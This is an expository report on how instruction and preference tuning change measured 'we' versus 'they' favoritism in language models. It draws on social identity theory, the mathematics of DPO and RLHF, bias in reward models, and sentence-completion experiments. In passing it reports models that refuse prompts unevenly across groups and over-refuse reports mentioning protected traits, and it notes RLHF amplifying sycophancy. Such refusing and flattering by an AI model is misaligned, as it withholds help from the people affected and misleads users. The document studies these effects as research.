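# How post-training changes measured ingroup favoritism in language models

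## Group favoritism in people and the stages of training a language model

Ingroup favoritism is the tendency to treat or judge a group better because it is one's own. Psychologists have studied it in people since the mid-twentieth century. More recently, researchers have looked for it in the output of large language models. These models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting text that people wrote. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, tested 77 models and found that nearly all of those trained only to predict text wrote more positively about "we" than about "they".

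Companies usually train a model further before offering it to the public, so that it follows instructions and gives answers that people rate highly. This further training often lowers the measured favoritism. The lower score could mean that the tendency is gone, or that it is missing only from ordinary conversations and could come back when circumstances change. In some cases, the further training may have introduced a preference that the earlier model lacked.

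### Minimal groups and social identity theory

One established explanation of hostility between groups is that they come to dislike each other when they compete for something scarce, such as money or power. Around 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues designed an experiment without any competition, past quarrel or acquaintance between the groups. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe the procedure in *Minimal Group Effect*. Participants aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen, or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The experimenters then privately told each participant which group they belonged to, such as the "overestimators" or the Klee group. They said the groups were based on the participants' answers, but assigned them at random. Each participant then divided money between pairs of other participants, knowing only each one's code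 number and group, and never received any of the money they divided.

Participants chose from tables of options that set different aims against each other. In an invented example, one option might give 15 points to a member of the participant's own group and 18 to an outsider, while another gives 9 and 3. The first option is better for both recipients, but the second puts the participant's own group ahead. In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) report that participants favored their own group, and that they cared more about beating the other group than about getting as much as possible for their own. Fairness also influenced their choices, so the favoritism was only partial. It persisted when experimenters told participants that the groups were random.

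Tajfel and Turner developed social identity theory to explain this. In their account, people want to think well of themselves, and part of their self-image comes from the groups they belong to. A group's standing depends on how it compares with other groups, so people look for comparisons that favor their own. Money was the only thing to compare in the experiment, which would explain why participants gave up some of it so that their group would get more than the other.

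Critics suspected that the participants were doing what they thought the experimenter wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that only a tiny minority had guessed the hypothesis, and even they did not always act on it. They also asked why a hint from the experimenter would produce discrimination so much more easily than, say, an even split. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a recent critique of social psychology's picture of human nature, points out that the set-up removed merit, need and past dealings, which people normally consider when they share things out. That seems a good reason to doubt the size of the effect in daily life, but a weaker reason to doubt that it exists.

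Newer data support its existence. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, had 1,850 people choose between a selfish and a generous split of points. The odds of a generous choice, meaning its probability divided by the probability of a selfish one, were 4.57 times as high when the other person was on their own team. This figure is an odds ratio, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Favoritism appeared in every country, though its size varied a lot. These groups were not quite minimal, however, since participants had first competed against a member of the other team for a bonus.

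### Liking one's own side and hostility to the other

People who give more to their own group may not dislike other groups. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argued that psychologists had wrongly treated love of the ingroup and hatred of the outgroup as inseparable. Her best evidence was a survey of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost all rated themselves above every other group on qualities such as honesty and trustworthiness, but the correlation between how highly a group regarded itself and how much distance it kept from outsiders was essentially zero.

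She also cited laboratory studies in which the bias nearly vanished when participants handed out negative outcomes instead of rewards. This second set of evidence has held up less well. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report, from a 2017 meta-analysis, that few studies confirmed the difference and others found none.

The two attitudes can still increase together, and Brewer thought this was most likely when one group sees another as a threat. In a South African study she discusses, Black participants who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes toward Afrikaners. How strongly they identified with their group was not correlated with their attitudes toward English Whites.

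Research on language models needs the same distinction. *Ingroup solidarity* here means more positive language about "we" than about "they", and *outgroup hostility* means more negative language about "they" than about "we". Further training could reduce insults about "they" without changing praise of "we", in which case only hostility would fall. Both scores can be slightly misleading because they are comparisons. Measured hostility also falls if a model becomes more negative about "we".

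### Dehumanization

Dehumanization means denying other people full humanness. Haslam's 2006 review, *Dehumanization*, divides it into two forms by which human qualities the speaker denies.

In the animal-like form, the speaker denies people whatever separates humans from animals, such as self-control, moral sense and higher thought. The speaker may compare them to apes, rats or parasites, usually with disgust and contempt. In the machine-like form, the speaker denies people qualities that are central to human nature, whether or not other species share them, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity and a will of their own. The speaker then sees them as objects or automata, typically with indifference. Haslam's examples include medicine that treats patients as standard cases.

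The animal-like form is much easier to find in text. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) treats vermin metaphors, moral disgust and the denial of agency as components of dehumanization and introduces ways to measure several such components by computer. A cold passage that describes people as interchangeable units may contain no negative words, so a program that only sorts sentences into positive and negative would probably miss it.

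Psychologists disagree about whether the subtler kinds of dehumanization differ from plain dislike. Haslam thought they did, because people attribute fewer complex emotions to outsiders, both pleasant and unpleasant, and dislike alone would not predict that. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* reports the finding in its title, which is evidence against Haslam's model. *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* raises a similar doubt about the studies of emotions. Neither doubt applies to open comparisons to vermin, but it is safer to read scores based on subtle differences in traits as partly measuring dislike.

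A related idea is moral exclusion, which means treating some people as if fairness doesn't apply to them. It ranges from genocide to indifference toward other people's suffering. Here, *conditional exclusion* means withholding concern, fairness or benefits from people because of the group they are placed in. A model could do this politely, for instance by recommending less help for people of one nationality.

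### From base model to chatbot

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train a *base model* only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous collection of text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of their model's development, and they used up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the main part of base-model training. A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since lists of questions also occur on the web.

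*Post-training* covers everything after that. In *instruction tuning*, developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good answers. In *preference tuning*, they train it toward answers that human or AI raters prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an influential version that started from the base model GPT-3:

1. The researchers trained GPT-3 on answers that hired labelers had written.
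2. Labelers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt.
3. From these rankings a second network, the reward model, learned to give any answer a single numerical score.
4. The researchers trained the language model by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, to produce answers that scored well.

Steps 2 to 4 make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Many current training recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

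Post-training is short compared with base training. For their 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues count about 47 days of base training and 9 days of post-training. A short stage can still change a model profoundly, but the difference in length makes it reasonable to ask how much of what the model learned in base training remains after post-training. The stages also overlap, because the same team deliberately mixed instruction data into the late part of base training. A comparison that starts from such a base model may therefore miss some of the effect of instruction data.

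Researchers isolate the effect of post-training by giving the same test to a *matched pair*, a base model and a post-trained model built from it. If the models were unrelated, differences in size and pretraining text could also affect the comparison. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models from four developers with their final post-trained versions. For three of the six, the developers had also released copies saved after each stage of post-training, so researchers can see at which stage a change appears.

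### Why text prediction reproduces group attitudes

Base training contains no instruction to be fair or unfair. For every token, the training procedure computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters to make the average penalty smaller. Suppose that in a certain kind of text 30% of the sentences beginning "They are" continue with something hostile, and that the model gives hostile continuations a total probability *p*. Counting only whether the continuation is hostile, the average penalty is

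−0.3 log *p* − 0.7 log(1 − *p*),

and it is smallest when *p* is exactly 0.3. Training therefore pushes the model toward the frequencies in the text, prejudices included.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed the effect with an older and much simpler technique in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. Their purely statistical model, trained on ordinary web text, reproduced a range of biases that psychologists had found in people with the Implicit Association Test, a timed test of how closely people link two ideas.

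Hu and colleagues looked for the we/they gap in human-written sentences from four large web collections of the kind developers use for base training. The odds of a positive sentence were 68% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 70% higher after "They are". Of the 56 models they tested with only those openings, 44 showed ingroup solidarity statistically indistinguishable from the human average.

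A base model learns from web text written by many groups, in which "we" may refer to a plumbing company on one page and a congregation on the next. *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2025) uses "bias" to mean output that a reader could plausibly take for favoritism or hostility if a person had written it. This report uses "favoritism" in the same limited sense, to describe a pattern in outputs. The word does not imply that the model has a group, or the need for self-esteem on which social identity theory rests.

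### Four possible outcomes of post-training

When a base model shows strong outgroup hostility and its post-trained version shows almost none, several explanations fit the result. The correct one may differ between measures, so hostile sentences and biased hiring choices need separate explanations.

*Removal* would mean that the model no longer has the tendency. The tendency would not appear in responses to ordinary prompts, in indirect tests, or in practical choices. Instructing the model to answer as a partisan, or training it further on hostile text, would have no more effect than on a model that had never had the tendency. No finite set of tests can prove removal, but each test that could have exposed the tendency and did not makes removal more credible.

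*Suppression* means that the tendency is weaker on ordinary prompts but still appears elsewhere. A model might describe two nationalities in equally kind words when a user asks about them, but recommend applicants of one nationality more often. Prama and colleagues consider it an open question how deeply such training changes a model's internal workings, because biases that seemed to be gone have reappeared under certain conditions.

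The tendency may also *return under some condition*: a persona prompt (an instruction to answer as a person of a stated identity), a changed context, or modest further training. Such a return is easy to demonstrate but hard to interpret. A model with no favoritism of its own could imitate the partisans it read in training, much as a novelist with no prejudices can write a bigot's dialogue. A return after further training is also hard to interpret, since enough hostile examples would probably make any model hostile.

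How easily the tendency comes back helps show whether any of it survived post-training. If 200 hostile examples restored a post-trained model's old level of hostility, but an equally capable model that never had the tendency needed 5,000 to reach that level, something survived post-training. If the second model also needed only 200, the examples taught the hostility afresh, and its return is not evidence that post-training had merely suppressed it.

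The comparison model would have to be trained from scratch on bias-free text. Hu and colleagues judged the cost of training a set of such models prohibitive and retrained existing models instead. The comparison would also be hard to interpret, because a model that had never read a hostile sentence might learn hostility slowly just because it lacked the vocabulary. A cheaper check is to compare how fast the post-trained model relearns favoritism with how fast it learns an unrelated habit that its base model never showed. If it relearns favoritism much faster, suppression becomes more likely, although the new habit may simply be harder to learn.

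Finally, post-training may have *newly created* the favoritism. The base model would then show little or no preference and the post-trained model a clear one, or the preference would switch from one group to another. The first pattern can also be a measurement artifact. A base model asked to choose between two job applicants may ramble, so its choices look random even if it has a preference. Post-training then enables it to answer, and the existing preference becomes measurable.

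The other artifact comes from the prompt. Chat models often cannot handle the bare sentence openings that suit base models, so researchers give them a longer request. Hu and colleagues had a few models that could handle both. Switching to the longer request lowered both solidarity and hostility in one model and raised both in another. Where the base and chat models in a pair received different prompts, some of the gap between them may come from the wording.

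## How instruction tuning and preference tuning change what a model says

Post-training adjusts the parameters that base training set. Its examples and penalties determine which sentences become rarer, by how much, and on which prompts.

### From example answers to a reward score

Instruction tuning applies the same next-token penalty as base training, but to answers that people wrote as good examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* used examples for about 13,000 prompts. If the writers never insult a group, this stage makes insults less likely on similar prompts. However, the examples include only good answers, so they don't mark a hostile answer as worse than a clumsy one.

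Preference tuning supplies that comparison, through a reward model that gives a score r(x, y) to answer y on prompt x. Most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links scores to raters' choices between two answers:

probability that raters prefer y₁ to y₂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Raters choose each answer half the time when the scores are equal, and choose the higher-scoring one about 88% of the time when the scores differ by 2.

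The reward model predicts its raters' preferences imperfectly, and the raters also disagree with each other. In OpenAI's project, labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models trained on some labelers predicted the others' choices about 70% of the time.

### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

If training maximized the score alone, the model could drift toward odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate, or give the same high-scoring answer again and again. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard remedy, which is to maximize

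average reward − β × (distance from the starting model).

The starting model is usually the one that instruction tuning produced. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probability, averaged over the tuned model's answers. This objective has an exact ideal solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

- π*(y|x) is the probability that the ideal tuned model gives answer y to prompt x.
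- π_ref(y|x) is the probability of the same answer in the starting model, also called the reference model.
- r(x, y) is the reward.
- β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.
- Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1.

Suppose a prompt about immigrants has only two possible completions, a hostile one with probability 0.20 and a neutral one with probability 0.80. The hostile completion's reward is 2 lower than the neutral one's, and β is 0.5. The odds of the hostile completion start at 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Tuning multiplies them by exp(−2/0.5), or about 0.018, which lowers the odds to about 0.0046 and the probability to about 0.005.

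On a second prompt with the same starting probabilities, raters prefer neither completion. The rewards are equal, so tuning multiplies the odds by exp(0) = 1 and the probability of the hostile completion stays at 0.20.

β can matter as much as the raters' views. With β at 2 instead of 0.5, the same raters would lower the first probability only to about 0.08.

DPO has the same ideal solution and aims for it by minimizing this loss:

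L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

Here y_w is the answer that raters preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and π_θ is the model being trained. E is the average over all rated pairs, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is largest when the model's implied scores rank the rejected answer above the preferred one. Neuron-level studies of DPO have looked for the parts of the network that produce this shift.

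### Why a lower probability is not erasure

Because the exponential in the ideal solution is never zero, the ideal tuned model can still give any answer that the starting model could, however rarely. The objective does not reward the model for losing the ability to write a hostile sentence.

The formula also preserves the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers with equal rewards. For example, a starting model might complete a sentence with an insult to group A three times as often as with an insult to group B. If raters dislike both insults equally, the ratio is still three to one after tuning, even if insults have become 50 times rarer. The model would score much better on a test that counts insults, but no better on one that compares how often each group is insulted.

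Tuning can also amplify a slight preference among raters. Suppose raters favor praise of one country over equivalent praise of another by 55 to 45, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. With β at 0.1, a model that starts evenly split between the two answers ends up giving the favored one 88% of the time. Post-training could create a national preference in this way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes the same mechanism for flattery. In that analysis, models agree with users more after tuning if agreeable answers score higher on average than other answers. The same algebra applies to any trait that correlates with the reward.

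So far each prompt has had its own solution. In a real network the same parameters produce every answer, so training on one prompt can change the answers to others, including prompts no rater saw. OpenAI's training data was over 96% English, yet the tuned model could write a story in French on request and answer questions about computer code. The researchers showed this with selected examples and did not measure how often it happened.

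The tuned model's behavior toward people improved less consistently. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when prompted to produce toxic text, the tuned model was much more toxic than GPT-3. The researchers had prioritized helpfulness to the user over avoiding harm during training, so greater obedience would explain all three results. Developers have since trained models to refuse many such requests, so this 2022 result is a poor guide to current chatbots. It still shows that preference tuning can leave a model able to produce hostile text.

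Post-training may barely change associations that raters never see. *Aligning to What?* (2025) measures how models associate African American English with less prestigious jobs and other traits. Most of these scores did not change significantly in a Mistral model after post-training, though they changed somewhat more in Meta's Llama 3.

### Three routes to a lower hostility score

A model can get a lower hostility score because its content changes, because its tone becomes more positive in general, or because it refuses to answer.

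People usually hope that tuning will change the content of what a model writes. For example, a model that used to complete "They are" with an insult would instead write about neighbors moving in, while its sentences about "we" would stay the same.

Preference data seem to push models toward a more pleasant tone overall, whichever group a sentence describes. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compares preferred and rejected answers in two widely used collections of ratings and finds the preferred ones significantly more positive in both. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that when developers trained a chatbot to earn more "love" reactions from users, its answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed.

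If preference tuning rewards positive sentences equally after "We are" and "They are", it would not change the odds ratio between them, at least at the optimum of the training objective. For example, a model that writes positive sentences 40% of the time after "We are" and 25% of the time after "They are" has an odds ratio of 2. If tuning multiplies both odds by six, the rates rise to 80% and 67%, but the odds ratio is still 2. The same reasoning applies to negative sentences. If preference tuning does lower the odds ratio, then either the reward treats the two openings differently or the change spread from other prompts through the shared parameters.

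Refusals lower the score by removing sentences from the count, or by replacing hostile sentences with neutral ones. Reward models may encourage refusals. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions about the best and worst thing ever. Noncommittal answers such as "depends" were among the few that scored well on both. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models trained to predict preferences contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons overall, and in more than half of those that tested vagueness.

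Refusals also vary with the group in the prompt. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), among religious groups, every model refused most often for Jews and Muslims. Among nationalities, Americans, Canadians and French people consistently had some of the lowest refusal rates, and Mexicans had some of the highest. In a test, a model could therefore produce hostile text less often about Mexicans than about Americans just because it refused more prompts about Mexicans. *Silenced Biases* (2025) uses the term in its title for biases that refusals hide.

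A refusal can be a form of conditional exclusion. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, found that models often refused reports from people whose description included a protected trait such as race or gender, which discarded useful information. Instructing the model to be careful raised the refusal rate. Such a model would do well on a test of hostile language while ignoring the people its safety training was supposed to protect.

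Researchers can tell the three routes apart fairly easily if they count refusals separately and report the raw rates for "we" and "they" next to the ratio.

### Social bias in reward models

Researchers say that a reward model "prefers" the answer it scores higher. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) measured such preferences by turning existing bias datasets into pairs of answers. One dataset, StereoSet, provides short contexts with different continuations. After a sentence about a Hispanic professor, the stereotypical continuation is that he came to the country illegally, and the anti-stereotypical one is that he is a legal citizen. The researchers counted how often the reward model scored each kind higher. They used 2,123 such pairs on 27 models and studied five highly ranked reward models in detail.

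Four of the five looked almost neutral overall. Skywork-8B, the most downloaded of them, preferred the stereotype in about 51% of pairs. Broken down by topic, its preferences were much less even:

| Topic of the pair | Skywork-8B's preferred continuation | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Stereotype | 64% |
| Profession | Stereotype | 58% |
| Race | Anti-stereotype | 57% |
| Religion | Anti-stereotype | 60% |

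The religion figure is based on only 78 pairs and could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence for the general pattern. Of the 16 models in the study built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 significantly preferred occupational ones, while none significantly preferred the opposite in either category. On race, seven preferred stereotypes and seven preferred the opposite.

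Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that current preference data seem to reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not those about gender and work. The base model may also explain part of this reduction, because a reward model's base model family predicted its avoidance of racial and religious stereotypes better than its rank on a standard benchmark did.

Different tests of the same bias also gave conflicting results. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference between "he" and "she" in sentences about occupations, yet it had the strongest preference of the five for gender stereotypes on StereoSet, at 67%. InternLM2-7B, the only one of the five that clearly avoided stereotypes overall, mildly preferred them when the prompt included an instruction to continue the text. The researchers did not train any chatbot using these scores, so the effect on a finished model is unknown.

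A low score for a group's name does not necessarily indicate hostility. Christian and colleagues also compared their ten reward models with votes on a website where people rank thousands of things, people and concepts. The voters ranked "Black people" around 203rd, while the models ranked it around 6,591st on average. The voters were not a representative sample, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In a further search with one of the models, "Jews" was among the lowest-scoring answers for both the greatest and the worst thing ever. Hostility would have produced a high score for "worst", so the pattern looks more like avoidance of the topic, which the researchers suspect is a side effect of training for harmlessness.

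These preferences can come from the ratings. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, added short sentences such as "I am a woman" to the start of otherwise identical answers. One reward model, trained on legal advice from Reddit with upvotes as ratings, preferred the answer with that sentence to the plain one in 98.8% of cases. The base models differed in which identities they favored, but after training on Reddit data, the reward models all favored "woman" over "man" and tended to favor "black" over "white". Training on a dataset of machine-written answers from Anthropic reversed the racial preference. Adding random identity sentences to the training data greatly reduced the effect.

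The base model has a lasting effect on broader values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from different base models on identical ratings. Those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. The difference persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of the ratings.

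The two results are compatible if strong cues in the ratings override the base model's leanings, but those leanings survive where the ratings contain little information. If that is right, a reward model meant to correct a base model's favoritism could inherit part of it. This is still a guess, because none of these studies compared "we" with "they".

### Raters and written rules

The rewards reflect the choices of particular people following particular instructions. For its 2022 project, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. It selected them partly for their ability to recognize harmful text and their agreement with the researchers. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. For most comparisons, only one contractor gave a judgment.

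Written rules can have unplanned effects. The instructions encouraged labelers to reward admissions of uncertainty, and the researchers suspect that this is why the model hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin.

Some developers now have a language model do the rating, guided by a written rubric. The developer's rules then influence the data more directly, but so do any biases in that model.

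It is hard to predict whose opinions a reward model will match. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven older reward models with American opinion surveys. The models' scores best matched the views of people from the South with less formal education, which developers probably did not intend. Adding a description of another group to the prompt made little difference.

Rules for raters also affect which groups receive protection. OpenAI's labelers checked, among other things, whether an answer denigrated a "protected class", meaning a group that discrimination law covers, such as a race or religion. Supporters of a rival football club and arbitrary groups in psychology experiments are not protected classes. Raters who follow such a rule might penalize an insult to Muslims but let a similar insult to rival fans pass.

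The prompts also limit what raters can correct. OpenAI took most of its prompts from customers, and labelers flagged denigrating answers too rarely for the researchers to compare models on that measure. Few customers would send only "They are" for the model to complete. If post-training changes how a model completes those words, most of the change probably generalizes from training on other prompts.

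## Sentence completions before and after tuning

The largest body of evidence on this question comes from having models finish sentences that begin "We are" or "They are" and comparing the tone. Hu and colleagues did this with 77 models. Of these, 56 could continue from those two words alone, and 13 of the 56 had already had some tuning. The other 21 were tuned models that needed a fuller prompt.

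### The procedure

For each model, the researchers collected 1,000 sentences with each opening. They drew each token at random according to the model's probabilities, excluding the least likely candidates, and limited each sentence to 50 tokens. They discarded sentences with fewer than ten characters or five words, and any that shared five consecutive words with another sentence.

When given only "We are" or "They are", GPT-4 typically apologized and asked for the rest of the message. When the researchers asked chat models to help finish the sentence, the models wrote near-copies of a few cheerful lines about being ready for any challenge. So the researchers added a random sentence from C4, a large collection of web text, before asking for a sentence starting with "We are" or "They are". Here, *bare prompt* means the two words alone, and *longer prompt* means the version with a context sentence.

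RoBERTa, a smaller language model trained on tweets, then sorted the sentences into positive, neutral and negative. Ten other classification methods gave broadly similar results.

For each model the researchers fitted two logistic regressions. The one for ingroup solidarity is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁ · We + β₂ · variety + β₃ · length

where p is the probability that a sentence is positive, and "We" is 1 for sentences that begin "We are" and 0 for the others. Variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It and length are in the equation because stunted or repetitive sentences suggest that the model was writing poorly. The odds ratio is exp(β₁). The regression for outgroup hostility has the same form, with negative sentences in place of positive ones and "They are" in place of "We are".

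Two thousand sentences give only moderate precision. For example, OpenAI's base model GPT-3 had a solidarity ratio of 1.96, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.61 to 2.40. If one model scores 1.8 and another 2.2, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What an odds ratio can hide

Positive rates of 40% for "we" and 25% for "they", as in the earlier example, give an odds ratio of 2. Rates of 90% and 82% give odds of 9.0 and 4.56 and almost the same ratio, 1.98, but the gap between the rates is 8 percentage points instead of 15.

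For the 56 models on the bare prompt, Hu and colleagues report that a "We are" sentence was 93% more likely to be positive and a "They are" sentence 115% more likely to be negative. This wording can mislead because both figures refer to odds. In the raw counts, about 48% of "We are" sentences and 32% of "They are" sentences were positive, so a "We are" sentence was about 50% more likely to be positive in the everyday sense. About 22% of "They are" sentences and 12% of "We are" sentences were negative.

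The ratio is least reliable when one outcome is rare. The table uses counts from the supplement to the preprint where Hu and colleagues first reported the study.

| Model | Negative "we" sentences per 1,000 | Negative "they" sentences per 1,000 | Hostility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 215 | 361 | 2.00 |
| Average of all 56 | 118 | 220 | 2.15 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 141 | 7.90 |
| Gemma-7B | 20 | 147 | 8.42 |

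Google's Gemma is about four times as hostile as OPT, an older model from Meta, when measured by the ratio. But OPT wrote more than twice as many negative sentences about "they". Gemma's ratio is high because it wrote almost nothing negative about "we". The researchers plotted nine models separately as outliers in hostility, and all nine wrote fewer negative "they" sentences than the average model. Ranking these models by how often they disparage outsiders would therefore give a very different order from ranking them by unequal treatment.

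### Results on the bare prompt

Only four of the 56 models showed no significant solidarity, and only six showed no significant hostility. Tuned models made up less than a quarter of the group, but among these exceptions they accounted for three of the four without solidarity and five of the six without hostility. All the models had the same two-word prompt, so its wording can't explain why tuned models were overrepresented.

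Hu and colleagues found that the models' pooled figures of 93% and 115% were significantly higher than the 68% and 70% for human-written web text. They could not distinguish the hostility ratios of 42 of the 56 individual models from the human one, but a wide confidence interval can also hide a difference.

This is a bit puzzling, because a model that matches the frequencies in its training text shouldn't exceed them. Part of the excess in hostility probably comes from the outliers. The contexts also differ, since "They are" on a web page usually follows a sentence that has already introduced somebody, while the models were given no preceding text. The four web collections also only approximate each model's training data. In *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, a commentary on the study, Savcisens (2025) considers biased training data the likely source of the pattern.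 Hu and colleagues' experiments retraining models on partisan tweets support the general idea that such text can raise both scores.

Larger models were not more favorable to "we", but they had very slightly higher hostility ratios. Even this small effect may have little to do with size, because the regression seems to let overall negativity vary by model family, but not the gap between "we" and "they". High ratios in a family of large models, such as LLaMA, can therefore look like an effect of size. Within the OPT family, the hostility ratio was lower at 66 billion parameters (2.01) than at 125 million (2.31).

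### Instruction tuning with the same prompt

In three model families, the base and tuned models can be compared because both received the bare prompt. BLOOMZ is the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model. OPT-IML is the tuned version of OPT. Dolly 2.0, from Databricks, is a tuned version of Pythia, a family of open research models. None of the three tuned models had preference tuning.

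Across these families, Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning significantly lowered hostility but not solidarity. In the preprint's regression, the tuned models' hostility ratio was 0.76 times that of the base models, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.85. For solidarity the factor was 1.02. The individual pairs look less orderly:

| Base model and tuned version | Solidarity ratio | Hostility ratio |
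|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M, BLOOMZ-560M | 1.60 → 1.02 | 1.58 → 1.13 |
| BLOOM-1.1B, BLOOMZ-1.1B | 1.58 → 1.82 | 2.07 → 1.42 |
| BLOOM-1.7B, BLOOMZ-1.7B | 2.54 → 1.70 | 2.76 → 1.13 |
| BLOOM-3B, BLOOMZ-3B | 1.82 → 1.73 | 2.08 → 1.15 |
| OPT-1.3B, OPT-IML-1.3B | 1.80 → 1.71 | 1.71 → 1.55 |
| OPT-30B, OPT-IML-30B | 1.93 → 2.52 | 1.87 → 2.57 |
| Pythia-2.8B, Dolly2.0-3B | 2.17 → 2.31 | 1.83 → 2.69 |
| Pythia-6.9B, Dolly2.0-7B | 1.96 → 1.80 | 2.10 → 1.70 |
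| Pythia-12B, Dolly2.0-12B | 1.97 → 1.96 | 2.17 → 1.91 |

Hostility fell in all four BLOOM pairs, mostly by a large amount. Among the other five pairs, it fell in three and rose in two, with little change on average. The reported drop in hostility after instruction tuning therefore comes largely from BLOOMZ, and something in that model's tuning data may have mattered more than instruction tuning itself.

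Across the four BLOOM pairs combined, the share of negative "they" sentences fell from about 17% to 12% after tuning, while the share of negative "we" sentences rose slightly, from about 9% to 10%. Positive sentences fell from 54% to 40% after "We are" and from 38% to 30% after "They are". BLOOMZ therefore wrote more neutrally about both groups. Its hostility ratio fell both because it wrote fewer negative "they" sentences and because it wrote slightly more negative "we" sentences.

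The smaller OPT pair shows more clearly that a lower hostility ratio is not necessarily an improvement. Its ratio fell from 1.71 to 1.55 even though negative sentences about "they" increased from 306 to 360 per 1,000. The ratio fell because negative sentences about "we" increased by a larger proportion, from 204 to 268.

### Preference tuning and the change of prompt

Hu and colleagues compared several base models with versions that developers had preference-tuned on ratings. Solidarity and hostility both tended to be lower after tuning. In Meta's Llama 2, a typical case, the three base models had solidarity ratios between 1.69 and 2.22, while the chat models had ratios between 1.11 and 1.39. Hostility ratios were between 3.87 and 5.65 in the base models and between 0.72 and 0.94 in the chat models, so the chat models were no more likely to write negative sentences about "they" than about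 "we".

The obvious problem is that the base models got the bare prompt and the preference-tuned models got the longer one. For the few tuned models that could respond to both, Hu and colleagues give figures that show how much the prompt alone can do:

| Tuned model | Solidarity: bare → longer prompt | Hostility: bare → longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.94 → 1.32 | 8.66 → 1.27 |
| Jurassic-2 Jumbo Instruct | 2.01 → 1.45 | 2.03 → 1.14 |
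| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 2.61 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 1.59 |
| Dolly2.0-3B | 2.31 → 1.19 | 2.69 → 1.89 |
| Dolly2.0-7B | 1.80 → 0.98 | 1.70 → 1.43 |
| Dolly2.0-12B | 1.96 → 0.99 | 1.91 → 1.96 |
| PaLM 2 (text-bison) | 0.96 → 1.54 | 1.03 → 1.03 |

(The researchers describe PaLM 2 as rising on both measures, but the preprint's tables have its hostility at 1.03 under either prompt.)

Gemma is the most striking case. On the bare prompt, its base model had a hostility ratio of 8.42 and its tuned version had 8.66, so tuning did not lower the ratio. On the longer prompt, the tuned version had a ratio of 1.27. Comparing the base model on the bare prompt with the tuned model on the longer one would wrongly suggest that tuning had eliminated nearly all of the hostility.

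One possible reason is that Gemma's developers tuned it on conversations, and a two-word prompt doesn't resemble a conversation, so it might bring out behavior close to the base model's. Tuning would then have suppressed the old pattern without removing it, leaving it intact wherever the input falls outside the format of the tuning data. However, this is only one model, and the ratio is based on 16 negative "we" sentences.

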